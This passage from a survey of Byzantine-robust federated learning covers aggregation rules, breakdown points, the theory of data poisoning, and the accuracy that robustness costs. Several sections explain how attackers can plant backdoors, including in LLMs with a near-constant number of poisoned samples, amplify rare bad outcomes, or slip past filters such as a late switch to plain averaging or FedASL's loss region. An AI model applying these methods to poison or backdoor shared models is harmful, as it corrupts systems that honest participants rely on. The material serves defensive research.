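Attackers may also slow training. In the same theorem, a factor of 1 − κB² reduces the speed of convergence. For three attackers among 20 participants, B² = 3 and the smallest possible κ, this factor is about 0.36, so the guarantee requires nearly three times as many rounds. Allouah and colleagues left open whether a better method could avoid the slowdown.

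### Why the breakdown point depends on who knows what

Suppose that 20 hospitals train a model and that up to 4 of them are malicious. In one round, four hospitals send the same update v, and the other sixteen send zero because the model already suits their data. Two explanations fit these messages:

- The four hospitals are honest and treat a disease that the model misdiagnoses. Four of the others are attackers who pretend to be satisfied. The honest average is v/4, and the model should change.
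- The four hospitals are the attackers. The other sixteen are honest and really are satisfied, so the model should stay as it is.

In the first case, the average squared distance between the honest updates and their mean is exactly three times the squared length of the mean. Setting B² = 3 is therefore just enough to cover this case, and at that value the theorem allows fewer than 4 attackers among 20 participants.

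By the same calculation, if only k honest participants have data that would still change the model, B² must be at least (n − f)/k − 1. With this value, the breakdown condition reduces to f < k. The model can therefore be guaranteed to learn something only if the honest participants whose data teaches it outnumber the attackers. If only one hospital treats the disease, a single attacker rules out a guarantee.

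The full proof constructs the worst case of this disagreement. The first f participants have their optimum at a point z, and the last f have theirs at zero. The n − 2f in the middle also have their optimum at zero, but their losses are so flat that the choice of model barely changes them. The honest participants' optimum lies close to z if the last f are malicious, and at zero if the first f are. The server receives the same information in both cases, so its model must be far from the optimum in at least one of them.

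Allouah and colleagues then made the middle losses flatter while moving z further away. When f/n is at or above the breakdown point, they can continue indefinitely without violating the limit on heterogeneity, so the error is unbounded. Below the breakdown point, B limits how flat the middle losses can be, and the flattest losses they used give the lower bound.

These results apply to the worst case for a given G and B, so a particular dataset with the same values may have a smaller error. However, Allouah and colleagues observed an early breakdown in practice when they trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest participants, each holding images of only one digit. They combined nearest-neighbour averaging in turn with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median (a version of the median for whole updates). All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the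 participants were malicious, although the older theory had allowed for almost half.

### Momentum removes noise but not heterogeneity

The theorems so far assume that honest gradients contain no noise from random batches, so that σ² is zero. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extended the analysis to noisy gradients. Up to constant factors, and without momentum, the squared length of the average honest gradient stops falling at

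$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa B^2}\,\big(G^2+\sigma^2\big).$$

If participants send momentum instead of their latest gradients, the part due to σ² disappears as training continues. The part due to G² remains because a hospital with unusual patients sends unusual updates in every round, and an attacker can do the same.

Ruan and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds for both parts, so a better analysis based on κ alone could not improve the result by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses an aggregation rule that makes the largest error its κ permits, always in a harmful direction. A particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, might still perform better than the worst case for its κ. The lower bound of Allouah and colleagues is weaker for rules with a large κ, but it applies to every aggregator.

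When data are heterogeneous, the guarantee depends heavily on the quality of the aggregator. With 2 attackers among 20 participants and B² = 3, the smallest possible κ is 0.125, which makes the factor in front of G² equal to 0.2. Doubling κ to 0.25 raises the factor to 1, and the guarantee no longer holds once κ reaches one third.

In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 4 of the 17 participants were malicious and the honest participants' data were heterogeneous. Momentum improved the results under all three attacks they tried, but the robust methods still did worse than averaging only the honest updates, which no real server could do.

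### Does more data reduce heterogeneity?

In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) derived the differences between honest participants' gradients from a model of how the data are generated, instead of assuming fixed values for G and B. They studied regression, in which a model predicts a number. In their setup, each honest participant has its own true relation between inputs and outputs and draws a new batch of examples in every round.

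The differences between gradients then have three sources. The first two are differences between the participants' true relations and noise in the outputs, which larger batches average away. The third depends on how far the current model is from the true relations, so it shrinks as training brings the model closer. This third source takes the place of B² and is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. If B² were 3 with batches of 100 examples, it would be about 0.3 with batches of 1,000, and the breakdown point would rise from 20 to 43 per cent.

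Keeping κB² below 1 therefore requires enough data, which a participant may be able to provide. The first source of difference remains no matter how large the batches are, and it adds to the final error in proportion to κ.

For this result, Toso and colleagues assume for linear regression that every honest participant's inputs have the same variance in all directions, and for nonlinear regression that all honest participants draw inputs from the same distribution. In the linear case, every honest participant's expected loss then has the same curvature, whereas the proof of the breakdown point relies on participants with very different curvatures. Such differences are common when participants see different inputs. For example, the loss of a hospital without old patients hardly changes when the model gets worse for old people, and more records of children would not alter that. Large batches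 therefore help when participants see the same kinds of cases, but they don't remove the limit when only a few participants see some kinds of cases.

### Similar honest data keep the damage small

In all these bounds, the damage depends on how much the honest participants differ. If the three participants had reported −0.6, 0 and 0.6, the unavoidable error would have been 0.3 instead of 3, and the excess loss 0.045 instead of 4.5. Below the breakdown point, the lower bound and the best guarantees both scale with G², so halving G cuts them to a quarter. Raynal and Troncoso's conclusion that participants must always accept a risk does not account for the size of the damage. An attacker's ability to get a false update past the aggregator matters less if every such update leads to nearly the same model.

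Karimireddy and colleagues showed that the error can vanish even when honest participants hold different data. If a model is large enough to fit all their examples perfectly, all honest gradients are zero at a common optimum, so G is zero. Training can then reach an exact optimum, provided the share of attackers is small enough given the remaining heterogeneity, which B measures.

But "exact" means only that the final model has the lowest possible loss on the honest participants' data. A small convex problem may have just one such model, in which case the attacker has not changed the final model. For a large neural network there are usually many, and they can give different answers on inputs that no honest participant holds. Any of them satisfies the theorem, including one with a backdoor that only such inputs trigger.

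## When do honest participants still gain from collaborating with attackers present?

A hospital deciding whether to join a collaboration needs the shared model to be better than the one it could train alone, even after attackers have done as much damage as they can. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved that this is possible when honest participants hold similar data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theory of how many examples learning takes.) Their theorem is the strongest result against reading Raynal and Troncoso's claim broadly, to mean that collaboration is worthwhile only if participants can recognise every harmful contribution.

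### A filter that lets some attackers through

In this setting, each participant, or *source*, contributes a dataset of m labelled examples. Honest sources all draw their examples at random from the same distribution. Attackers control fewer than half of the sources. They know everyone's data and the learning method, and can replace the datasets of the sources they control with anything.

The theorem uses the estimation error s(m). This is the ε for which m random examples are very likely to be ε-representative, so that they misstate no model's average loss by more than s(m). The learner works in three steps:

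1. It compares every pair of datasets by their *discrepancy*, the largest difference that any model shows between its average loss on one and its average loss on the other.
2. It accepts a source whose discrepancy from at least half of the other sources is no more than 2s(m).
3. It pools the data from the accepted sources and picks the model with the lowest average loss on them.

A model's loss measured on an honest dataset is off by at most s(m), so the discrepancy between two honest datasets is at most 2s(m). Because honest sources are in the majority, the filter accepts all of them. The corrupted sources are too few to pass by being close only to one another, so a corrupted source passes only if it lies within 2s(m) of some honest source. The loss measured on its data is then off by at most 3s(m).

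Let k be the number of honest sources and α the corrupted share. The pooled data misstate any model's loss by at most s(km) + 3α·s(m). Picking the model with the lowest measured loss can double this error, so the chosen model's true loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most

$$2\,s(km)+6\alpha\,s(m).$$

The term 2s(km) is what the honest sources would achieve by pooling their data without attackers, and 6α·s(m) is the most the attackers can add.

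This learner would lose Raynal and Troncoso's detection game, because an attacker whose dataset differs only slightly from honest ones always passes the filter. However, such an attacker can do only slight harm. The learner also doesn't need to know α.

### When the guarantee beats learning alone

Ignoring logarithmic factors, suppose s(m) = c/√m, where c is larger for more flexible classes of models. Twenty hospitals have 100 records each. A hospital that trains alone is guaranteed a loss within 2s(100) = 0.2c of the best possible. If two hospitals are corrupted, collaboration guarantees a loss within 2s(1,800) + 0.6·s(100), or about 0.11c, of the best possible. If six are corrupted, the guarantee is only within about 0.23c, which is worse than for training alone. If c = 0.5 and the loss is the error rate, these guarantees are within 10 percentage points of the best possible error rate for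 a hospital training alone, about 5 for collaboration with two corrupted hospitals and about 12 with six.

| Hospitals with 100 records each | Corrupted | Guaranteed excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training alone) | 0 | 0.20c |
| 20 | 0 | 0.04c |
| 20 | 2 | 0.11c |
| 20 | 4 | 0.17c |
| 20 | 6 | 0.23c |
| 100 | 10 | 0.08c |
| 100 | 2 | 0.03c |

The two guarantees are almost equal when five of the 20 hospitals are corrupted. With more hospitals and the same corrupted share, 2s(km) shrinks towards zero but 6α·s(m) stays the same. Since 6α·s(m) is smaller than 2s(m) only if α is below one third, the theorem gives no better guarantee for collaborating than for working alone when attackers control a third or more of the sources. Honest hospitals might still gain by joining, because the calculation compares two upper limits on error and the actual errors may be well below both.

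The figures also assume that the attackers' identities do not depend on the data. If an attacker could inspect every dataset before choosing which sources to corrupt, the guarantee would be weaker, with α replaced by its fourth root, which is 0.56 when α is 10 per cent. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this loss comes from their method of proof.

For large neural networks, the theorem guarantees very little. The constant c is roughly the square root of the VC dimension, so with a dimension of 10,000 and 100 records, s(m) is about 10, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Collaboration may still help in these cases, but the theorem does not prove it.

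The learner compares raw datasets, which participants in federated learning do not share, so the theorem does not directly contradict Raynal and Troncoso's results about updates. But Konstantinov and colleagues point out that Yin and colleagues and Alistarh and colleagues had already achieved nearly the same rate by exchanging gradients alone. Up to constants and logarithms, it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m}+\frac1m .$$

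Those proofs need stricter assumptions, such as a smooth or convex loss. Under these assumptions, honest participants can gain from collaborating without sharing their data or identifying every attacker.

Assuming that all honest participants draw data from the same distribution limits what they can gain from collaborating. Each hospital already sees every kind of patient and only needs more of them. The proof sketch of Theorem VI.1 omits this case.

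### More records or more participants?

Without attackers, 200 hospitals with 100 records each are as useful as 20 hospitals with 1,000 each. If attackers control a fixed share of the hospitals, the 20 larger ones are better off. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that for any learner there is a data distribution and an attack that push the error rate above α/(8m) with a probability of more than 5 per cent, even though a perfect model exists. Here α is the share of sources that attackers control, and m is the number of records per source. The bound does not depend on the number of sources, so when α is fixed, only more records per source can lower it.

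Whether honest participants can outvote attackers on rare inputs depends on how much data each participant has. Suppose each hospital has 100 records, 10 per cent of the hospitals are corrupted, and one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease. About a tenth of the honest hospitals will have a patient with the disease. Each corrupted hospital can submit an ordinary-looking dataset that includes one such patient with the wrong diagnosis. About as many hospitals then support the wrong diagnosis as the right one, whether there are 20 hospitals or 20,000. If each hospital had 10,000 records instead, nearly every honest one would have several patients with the disease, and the correct diagnosis would have a majority of about nine to one.

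In the example with 100 records, the limit α/8m is only about 0.01 per cent, though that could still be every patient with a very rare disease. The gap between this limit and the guarantee is large, because the limit falls in proportion to 1/m and the guarantee only to 1/√m. Yin and colleagues and Alistarh and colleagues proved that the slower rate is unavoidable for some estimation and optimisation problems.

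Adding participants helps if the number of attackers stays the same. With two corrupted hospitals, going from 20 to 100 hospitals in total improves the guarantee from 0.11c to 0.03c, because the corrupted fraction α falls from 10 to 2 per cent.

The learner must also know which source sent which example. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that any method that merges the data and ignores their origin can be left with an error rate above α/(8(1 − α)), however much data there is. For α = 10 per cent, that is 1.4 per cent. Suppose that 5 per cent of patients have a condition, so that 18 honest hospitals hold about 90 records of it among their 1,800. Two corrupted hospitals can fill 90 of their 200 records with the same condition and the wrong diagnosis. The merged data then contain as many wrong diagnoses of the condition as right ones. If the learner knows which hospital sent each record, it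 can find that two hospitals disagree with the other 18. Secure aggregation hides similar information from the server.

### One model for everyone, or one for each?

If honest participants see different kinds of inputs, the answer depends on whether they must all use the same model. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) studies participants whose inputs come from different distributions but who agree on the right answer for every input. At most a share α of them are malicious, and the aim is to give each honest participant a model that is accurate on its own distribution.

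No method that trains a single shared model can guarantee that honest participants gain from collaborating when attackers are present, even with unlimited data. Suppose only two hospitals treat a certain disease, and they report opposite diagnoses for the same symptoms. One of them is lying, and nothing in the other hospitals' data shows which. A shared model has to give one answer, so any method will produce the wrong one at least half the time in at least one of the two possible cases, where the first hospital is lying or where the second is.

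Separate models avoid the problem. Each of the two hospitals gets a model that agrees with its own reports, so the honest one gets a correct model whichever it is. Qiao proved that participants can still save a great deal of data in this way. The method works in rounds:

1. Find a group of at least nine tenths of the remaining participants whose data all fit a single model.
2. Test this model on new examples from every remaining participant. Those for whom it is accurate keep it and leave.
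3. Repeat with the others. At least half leave in each round, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants.
4. Once attackers could make up more than a tenth of those remaining, let each remaining participant learn from its own data alone.

Qiao measures the data needed by the *overhead*, the total number of examples from all participants divided by the number one participant would need to learn alone. If n participants each learn alone, the overhead is n. Qiao's method reduces it to the order of αn + ln n, where α is the fraction of participants who are malicious, provided n is at most of the order of the VC dimension. Leaving out constant factors, the overhead for 1,000 participants is about 17 if 1 per cent are malicious and about 107 if 10 per cent are, compared with 1,000 if each learns alone.

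Step 2 is a behaviour-based test, and it avoids the difficulty that Raynal and Troncoso describe. A participant's own examples are a fair sample of the inputs its own model has to handle, even though they may be a poor sample of everyone's inputs. Because testing takes far fewer examples than learning, the participant still saves most of the data it would have needed to train a model.

In return, each participant gets a narrower guarantee. A children's hospital gets a model that is accurate for children, but the theorem doesn't cover the model's accuracy for old people. If the hospital wants to learn about kinds of patients it has never seen, it faces the same problem as with the shared model.

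Participants with unusual data gain the least from collaborating. In the proof that an overhead of the order of αn is unavoidable, only one honest participant has informative data, and every attacker imitates it with a different set of made-up answers. No method can tell the honest participant from the attackers, so any method must learn a separate model for each of them, and the honest participant gets no help from anyone.

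Computing time is another obstacle, because the search in step 1 may have to try every sufficiently large group. With 20 participants, there are 211 groups of at least 18, but 1,000 participants form more than 10¹³⁹ groups of 900. Qiao conjectured that when the number of attackers grows with the number of participants, no efficient method can improve on learning alone by much more than a constant factor. The evidence is that finding a large group with consistent data is at least as hard as finding a large *clique*, a set of points in a network that are all connected to one another. Finding a large clique is NP-hard even to approximate.

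### Attackers can make any bad outcome more likely

The guarantees so far limit how much harm attackers can do. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) instead proves a minimum harm that attackers can always achieve. Its theorem holds for any way of combining contributions, including any defence, so it covers far more than Raynal and Troncoso's two families of aggregators.

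Choose any bad property that the final model might have, such as misdiagnosing a particular patient or having a high error rate. Let μ be the probability that the model has this property when everyone is honest. If attackers control f of the n participants, they can raise the probability to about

$$\mu^{\,1-p f/n} .$$

The number p, between 0 and 1, measures how freely a malicious participant can choose its messages. If p is 1, the participant can send any message that an honest participant could have sent. With a smaller p, the distribution of the malicious participant's messages must stay closer to the honest one.

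| Probability without attack | 10% malicious, p = 1 | 50% malicious, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6% | 32% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The attack exploits chance in training. Different random examples lead to different models, and attackers can favour the examples that make the bad outcome more likely. They don't need to mislabel any inputs, so checking the labels would not expose them. They also don't need to see honest participants' data or individual updates. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that knowing how the shared model changes from round to round is enough, so secure aggregation does not prevent the attack.

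The theorem has several conditions. The bad outcome must already be possible, since a probability of zero stays at zero. The attackers must choose which participants to corrupt before training starts. They must also be able to draw realistic samples of what every participant might send. This is a strong assumption, but Mahloujifar and colleagues defend it as the cautious way to define security. The contributions must also determine the final model. If the server makes its own random choices, the formula holds only if those choices are part of the exchanged messages or the attackers know them.

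Mahloujifar and colleagues explain that positive results are possible in general because their attack only amplifies a weakness that is already there. With enough honest data and a good filter, a high average error is so improbable that even a large relative increase leaves it improbable. But an error on one unusual patient may have a probability of 10 per cent without any attack, and their theorem predicts a noticeable increase in that case. Konstantinov and colleagues say their own positive result differs because Mahloujifar and colleagues allow sources to differ. This explanation is less convincing because the attack also works when all sources are alike.

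The theorem therefore shows that no aggregator can remove the risk entirely. The guaranteed increase is modest when there are few attackers, but it is only a minimum, and an attack designed for a specific system may cause a much larger one.

### How many poisoned examples can a task tolerate?

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer correctly on a chosen input, then no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Here n is the number of examples, not participants.

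For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner gives the right answer with at least a fixed probability. According to the conjecture, an attacker can reduce any learner's chance of a right answer to that of a random guess by inserting or removing, on average, at most on the order of N/n examples, where N is the number of examples the learner trains on. If n is 500 and N is 50,000, that is around 100 examples, or 0.2 per cent of the data. If n is 5,000, it is around 10. The value of n can differ between inputs. A handwritten 1 is easier to learn than an 8, so an attack on it should take more poisoned examples.

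The rule is based on the idea that a learner needs about n examples to learn the task at all. Once N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three kinds of task, in each case for learners that meet a fairness condition, such as not favouring any label in advance:

- *Bijection uncovering*: the learner can already sort inputs into the right groups and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. Here n grows with the number of groups.
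- *Instance memorisation*: the label of one input reveals nothing about any other, so n grows with the number of possible inputs.
- *Isotropic Gaussian classification*: each class forms a round cloud of points, and all the clouds have the same spread. Here n grows with the number of classes and with how closely the two nearest clouds overlap.

Memorisation shows most clearly why a task that takes more examples to learn can be poisoned by changing a smaller share of them. If there are 1,000 equally common inputs, a learner needs about 1,000 examples before it is likely to have seen a particular one. For the same reason, only about a thousandth of any training set concerns that input, and an attacker targeting it has to change only those examples.

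The conjecture cannot be applied directly to participants, because it describes a learner that does not know where each example came from and an attacker who can also delete honest people's examples. Suppose that 20 hospitals contribute 2,500 records each, 50,000 in total, and one hospital is malicious. Its 2,500 records are far more than the 10 that the conjecture treats as tolerable when n is 5,000. If one patient in 5,000 has a certain disease, the 19 honest hospitals hold about ten records of it, spread over seven or eight hospitals. The attacker can outnumber these records with false ones, but it is still only one hospital against seven or eight. The honest hospitals lose this advantage if only one of them treats the disease.

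Redundancy protects the hospitals here, as in the theorems on distributed optimisation. Voting among separately trained models also relies on redundancy and, according to Wang and colleagues, comes within a constant factor of the conjectured limit.

### Later theorems on targeted poisoning

Other researchers have since proved results close to the conjecture. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who knows which input the model will be given and replaces a share η of the training examples accordingly. If some model in the class makes no errors, the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee is of the order of d × η, where d is the VC dimension of the class. With d = 100 and constants left out, poisoning one example in 10,000 produces errors on about 1 per cent of targets, and poisoning one in 1,000 on about 10 per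 cent.

This agrees with the conjecture, because a class with VC dimension d needs on the order of d examples for moderate accuracy, and the guarantee becomes useless once about one example in d is poisoned. But Hanneke and colleagues proved their lower bound for each model class's hardest distribution, whereas the conjecture is meant to hold for every task and input.

Targeted attacks do more damage when even the best model makes errors. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attacker can then, in some cases, force any deterministic learner to make at least twice as many errors as the best model. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that a learner can do better by choosing its model partly at random, strongly favoring models that fit the data well. Its error rate exceeds the best model's by on the order of √(dη), ignoring logarithmic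 factors, and no learner can guarantee a smaller gap. With d = 100, poisoning one example in 10,000 adds about 10 percentage points, compared with 1 when the best model makes no errors. Collecting more data does not help if the poisoned share stays the same. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices in advance.

In all of these results, the attacker can prepare a different set of poisoned examples for each target. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture may therefore overestimate the power of untargeted attacks, in which one set of poisoned examples has to cause errors on many inputs at once. Participants who mainly care about average accuracy may be able to tolerate more poisoning than N/n.

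For large language models, the danger may be greater than the rule implies. A tolerance of N/n grows with the training set, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs barely changes with scale, at least for the narrow set of backdoors it tested. This result is compatible with the conjecture, which concerns the best possible defence, because ordinary training can fall far short of that. If the number needed stays constant as the total grows, a participant that supplies a tiny fraction of the data in a very large collaboration could still supply enough poisoned examples to plant a backdoor.

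## What does protection cost when nobody attacks?

A robust aggregator changes the model even if every participant is honest. It discards or scales down the updates that look most suspicious, and when nobody is attacking, all of those come from honest participants. This is most likely to affect participants with unusual data, whose updates may also be the most useful to the others.

### Two hospitals with a rare group of patients

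Ten honest hospitals train a model with a single parameter. The current model already suits the patients of eight hospitals, so these eight report 0. The other two treat a rare group of patients who need a higher value, and they report 1. The plain average is 0.2. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 drops the two lowest and the two highest reports, including both 1s. The remaining six zeros average to 0, so the other hospitals learn nothing from the two.

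A minority affects the result here only if it outnumbers f̂. If three hospitals report 1, one of their reports remains after trimming and the result is 0.17, compared with a plain average of 0.3. With f̂ = 1, the original two hospitals would have moved the result to 0.125.

More rounds of training don't help. If each hospital's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and the value that suits its patients, the trimmed mean keeps the parameter at 0 in every round. The average loss there is 0.1, and moving the parameter to 0.2 would lower it to 0.08. Only the two hospitals do worse than under plain averaging, with a loss of 0.5 each instead of 0.32. The other eight do slightly better, so they have no reason to notice that anything is wrong.

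### Every robust rule has this cost

Replacing the trimmed mean with another robust rule would not help the two hospitals. Any rule that is (f, κ)-robust against two attackers among ten must return exactly 0, because the eight zeros have no variance. The server would receive the same ten reports if the two hospitals were attackers, and in that case 0 would be the right answer.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that the worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate. In Chen and colleagues' version, the squared distance from the plain average can reach at least f̂/(n − f̂) times the variance of the updates. The ten hospitals are an instance of this worst case, since their squared error of 0.04 is 2/8 of their variance of 0.16.

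Without attackers, the trimmed mean never exceeds this minimum. The median has no f̂ to adjust, and it tolerates almost half of the participants being attackers, even when nobody expects that many. Its worst-case ratio for 20 participants is therefore always 0.82, while a trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 has a ratio of 0.11.

The loss of accuracy from protection is much easier to accept when all participants draw their data from the same source. Honest updates then differ only by chance, so a discarded update contains little that the others lack. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) presents methods for this case and argues that they achieve the best possible accuracy, apart from an unavoidable loss due to protection.

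### Guessing the number of attackers

The server has to choose f̂ without knowing f, the actual number of attackers. Chen and colleagues analysed every combination of the two.

Setting f̂ too low can ruin the result, because a trimmed mean then keeps some false values, however large they are. Chen and colleagues constructed a training problem on which such errors make the loss grow without limit, whatever the step size. Their theorem shows that this can happen, but doesn't establish it for every rule. The median, for example, doesn't use f̂.

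If f̂ is at least f, the error has a limit, but no rule that tolerates f̂ attackers can have a κ below

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f} .$$

For 20 participants, this gives:

| Assumed attackers, f̂ | None present | 2 present | 5 present | 9 present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.13 | possibly unlimited | possibly unlimited |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 | possibly unlimited |
| 9 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 4.50 |

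These numbers are squared errors relative to the variance of the honest updates, not lost percentage points of accuracy. At 0.11, the combined update can miss the honest average by a third of the typical distance between an honest update and that average. At 0.82, it can miss by nine tenths of that distance. When the system is set to tolerate five attackers, the error can reach 0.5 with all five present and 0.33 with none, so most of the error comes from the precaution.

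Chen and colleagues proved that Krum, applied after averaging each update with its nearest neighbours, stays within 84 times this minimum. The formula therefore correctly describes how the best achievable error grows, but a factor of 84 is too large to reassure the operator of a small network. The same fraction multiplies G² in the error that remains after training.

### How much accuracy training loses

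Yang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 without any attackers to measure how much accuracy is lost to robust aggregation. With plain averaging, the classifier reached about 89 per cent accuracy. When the data were highly heterogeneous and the aggregation rule had to tolerate seven attackers, accuracy fell to about 40 per cent with Multi-Krum and to about 10 per cent with the trimmed mean, which is no better than guessing among the ten classes. Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the trimmed mean brought accuracy back up to as much as 86 per cent, but only when the averaging step allowed for a single attacker.

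Chen and colleagues used the same images and the same type of network, with 16 participants and a trimmed mean. They gave each participant a random mix of the ten classes, very uneven in one version and nearly even in another. In half the runs all participants were honest, and in the other half four sent random noise. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent.

| f̂ | Very different data, no attackers | Similar data, no attackers | Very different data, 4 attackers | Similar data, 4 attackers |
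|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Without attackers, raising f̂, the estimated number of attackers, from 0 to 7 lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points when participants held very different data, but by only about 2 when their data were similar. When there were four attackers but f̂ was set to 3, the model was nearly useless with very different data and very poor even with similar data.

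When clients' data differed greatly and f̂ = 4, the model was, surprisingly, more accurate with four attackers than with none. This is probably because the trimmed mean always drops eight extreme values out of 16 for each weight. All eight are honest when nobody attacks, but attackers' noise often accounts for some of them, so fewer honest values are lost.

The table also allows a rough estimate of when protection is worthwhile. Suppose the server expects either no attack or exactly this one, and cares only about average accuracy. With very different data, f̂ = 4 lowers accuracy by 17 points if there is no attack and raises it by 45 if there is one, so it improves expected accuracy only if the chance of an attack is above 28 per cent. With similar data, the threshold is about 3 per cent. A real decision would also have to account for targeted attacks, whose effects average accuracy does not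 measure.

The size of the loss also depends on the training method. At f̂ = 7 with highly heterogeneous data, the trimmed mean reached 43 per cent in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 10 per cent in Yang and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues had each participant take dozens of training steps between rounds, while Yang and colleagues assume one step in their theory. Neither figure reliably predicts the result for another system.

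Nanjing University's *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025) suggests, based on work by Yang and colleagues, using robust aggregation for most of the training and switching to plain averaging near the end if all the machines are healthy. This makes sense in a data centre, where the main danger is a faulty machine that someone can find and replace. It is risky when participants may be hostile, because an attacker can behave well until the switch and then control the average with a single update.

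### Filters exclude honest participants with rare data

Wang and colleagues observed this exclusion in 2020, when they counted how often Krum and Multi-Krum accepted each participant's updates. Some honest participants held photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which were rare in the other participants' data. Krum never selected their updates. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only in rounds when several of them took part.

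The exclusion can reinforce itself. As the model comes to fit the majority, the majority's updates shrink towards zero while the minority's do not, so the minority stands out more. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a similar feedback loop in collaborative learning generally. Systems that favour participants whose data match the dominant pattern undervalue or exclude those with rare data, and may punish honest participants for being different. This is a criticism of how such systems choose and reward participants, not a measurement of robust aggregators.

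Some newer methods try to separate unusual data from bad data. For each participant, *FedPCA* (2025) uses the model's loss on the participant's data and a *dispersion score* meant to reflect the model's capacity on those data. When the loss is high, low dispersion suggests rare data and high dispersion suggests wrong labels. The server groups participants by these two measurements and treats each group differently. This may help with careless labelling, but participants report the measurements themselves, so a malicious participant could report values that make it look like a hospital with rare patients.

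Excluding unusual participants doesn't guarantee protection for the people their data describe. *Fairis* (2026) points out that Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all assume that malicious updates are outliers. An attacker can make the model treat one group unfairly while keeping the model's overall accuracy almost unchanged, so the malicious updates look ordinary. A collaboration could therefore exclude honest data about a minority and still accept an attack against that minority.

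### Choosing f̂

The best setting for f̂, the number of attackers the rule must tolerate, depends first on the heterogeneity of honest updates. Raising f̂ reduces accuracy only slightly when these updates barely differ, but much more when they differ widely.

The server can't determine the variance of the honest updates directly from the messages it receives. In the example of the ten hospitals, the honest variance is 0.16 if everyone is honest and zero if the two that reported 1 are attackers. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) notes that the most efficient rules with the strongest guarantees assume that the defender can somehow calculate the honest variance. It is safer to estimate it from a trial run with participants the organisers have checked, provided that these participants include the unusual hospitals. A trial with ten similar city hospitals would underestimate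 the variance.

The number of attackers is also uncertain. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies defences for a server that doesn't know this number. Guessing too low can be disastrous, while guessing too high is less harmful, so f̂ should be the largest realistic number of attackers rather than the largest number the mathematics allows. Checking who joins can lower that number, which reduces both the harm to honest minorities and the risk of attack.

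If the server selects participants at random for each round, f̂ needs a further margin. Suppose it draws 20 from a large population in which 10 per cent are malicious. It will draw two attackers on average, but more than two in about a third of rounds. With f̂ = 5, the chance that at least one of 50 rounds contains more than five attackers is still about 40 per cent. Raising f̂ to 7 reduces the chance of exceeding it to about 2 per cent, but the minimum κ without attackers is then 0.54, compared with 0.11 at f̂ = 2. Larger rounds would help because the malicious share would vary less between rounds.

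The cost also depends on the kind of attack. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* argues that robust rules are too conservative against participants who only mislabel their data and otherwise follow the protocol. Suppose one of the eight hospitals that should report 0 mislabels its records and reports −1. The average of the nine honest hospitals is 0.22. The plain average of all ten reports is 0.1, while the trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 is 0, which is further from the honest average. The plain average is closer only while the false report stays small.

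### Choosing δ

Clipping reduces a minority's influence less than trimming does. If the server shortens every report to a length of at most δ = 0.5, the two reports of 1 become 0.5 and the average is 0.1. The two hospitals keep half their influence, and two attackers who sent 1 would have the same influence.

A fixed clipping threshold δ is hard to choose well. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues) reports that fixed clipping before aggregation improves robustness against some attacks but is useless or even harmful against others. Adaptive thresholds avoid some of these problems, but the participants whose updates are being clipped should not be able to set the threshold.

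*Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) describes a rule called FedASL, which gives more weight to participants whose losses fall in a "good region" that the server calculates from the median and standard deviation of everyone's losses. The paper warns that such weighting may fail if unreliable participants are not a minority. If the losses are self-reported, even a single false report can widen the good region. Suppose nine participants report losses of about 0.5 and one reports 10. The median stays at 0.5, but the standard deviation rises to about 2.9. If the good region extends one standard deviation either side of the median, it includes any loss up to 3.4, so the liar's accomplices pass easily. FedASL's designers intended it for heterogeneous data rather than attacks, so this example is a warning against using it as a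 defence.

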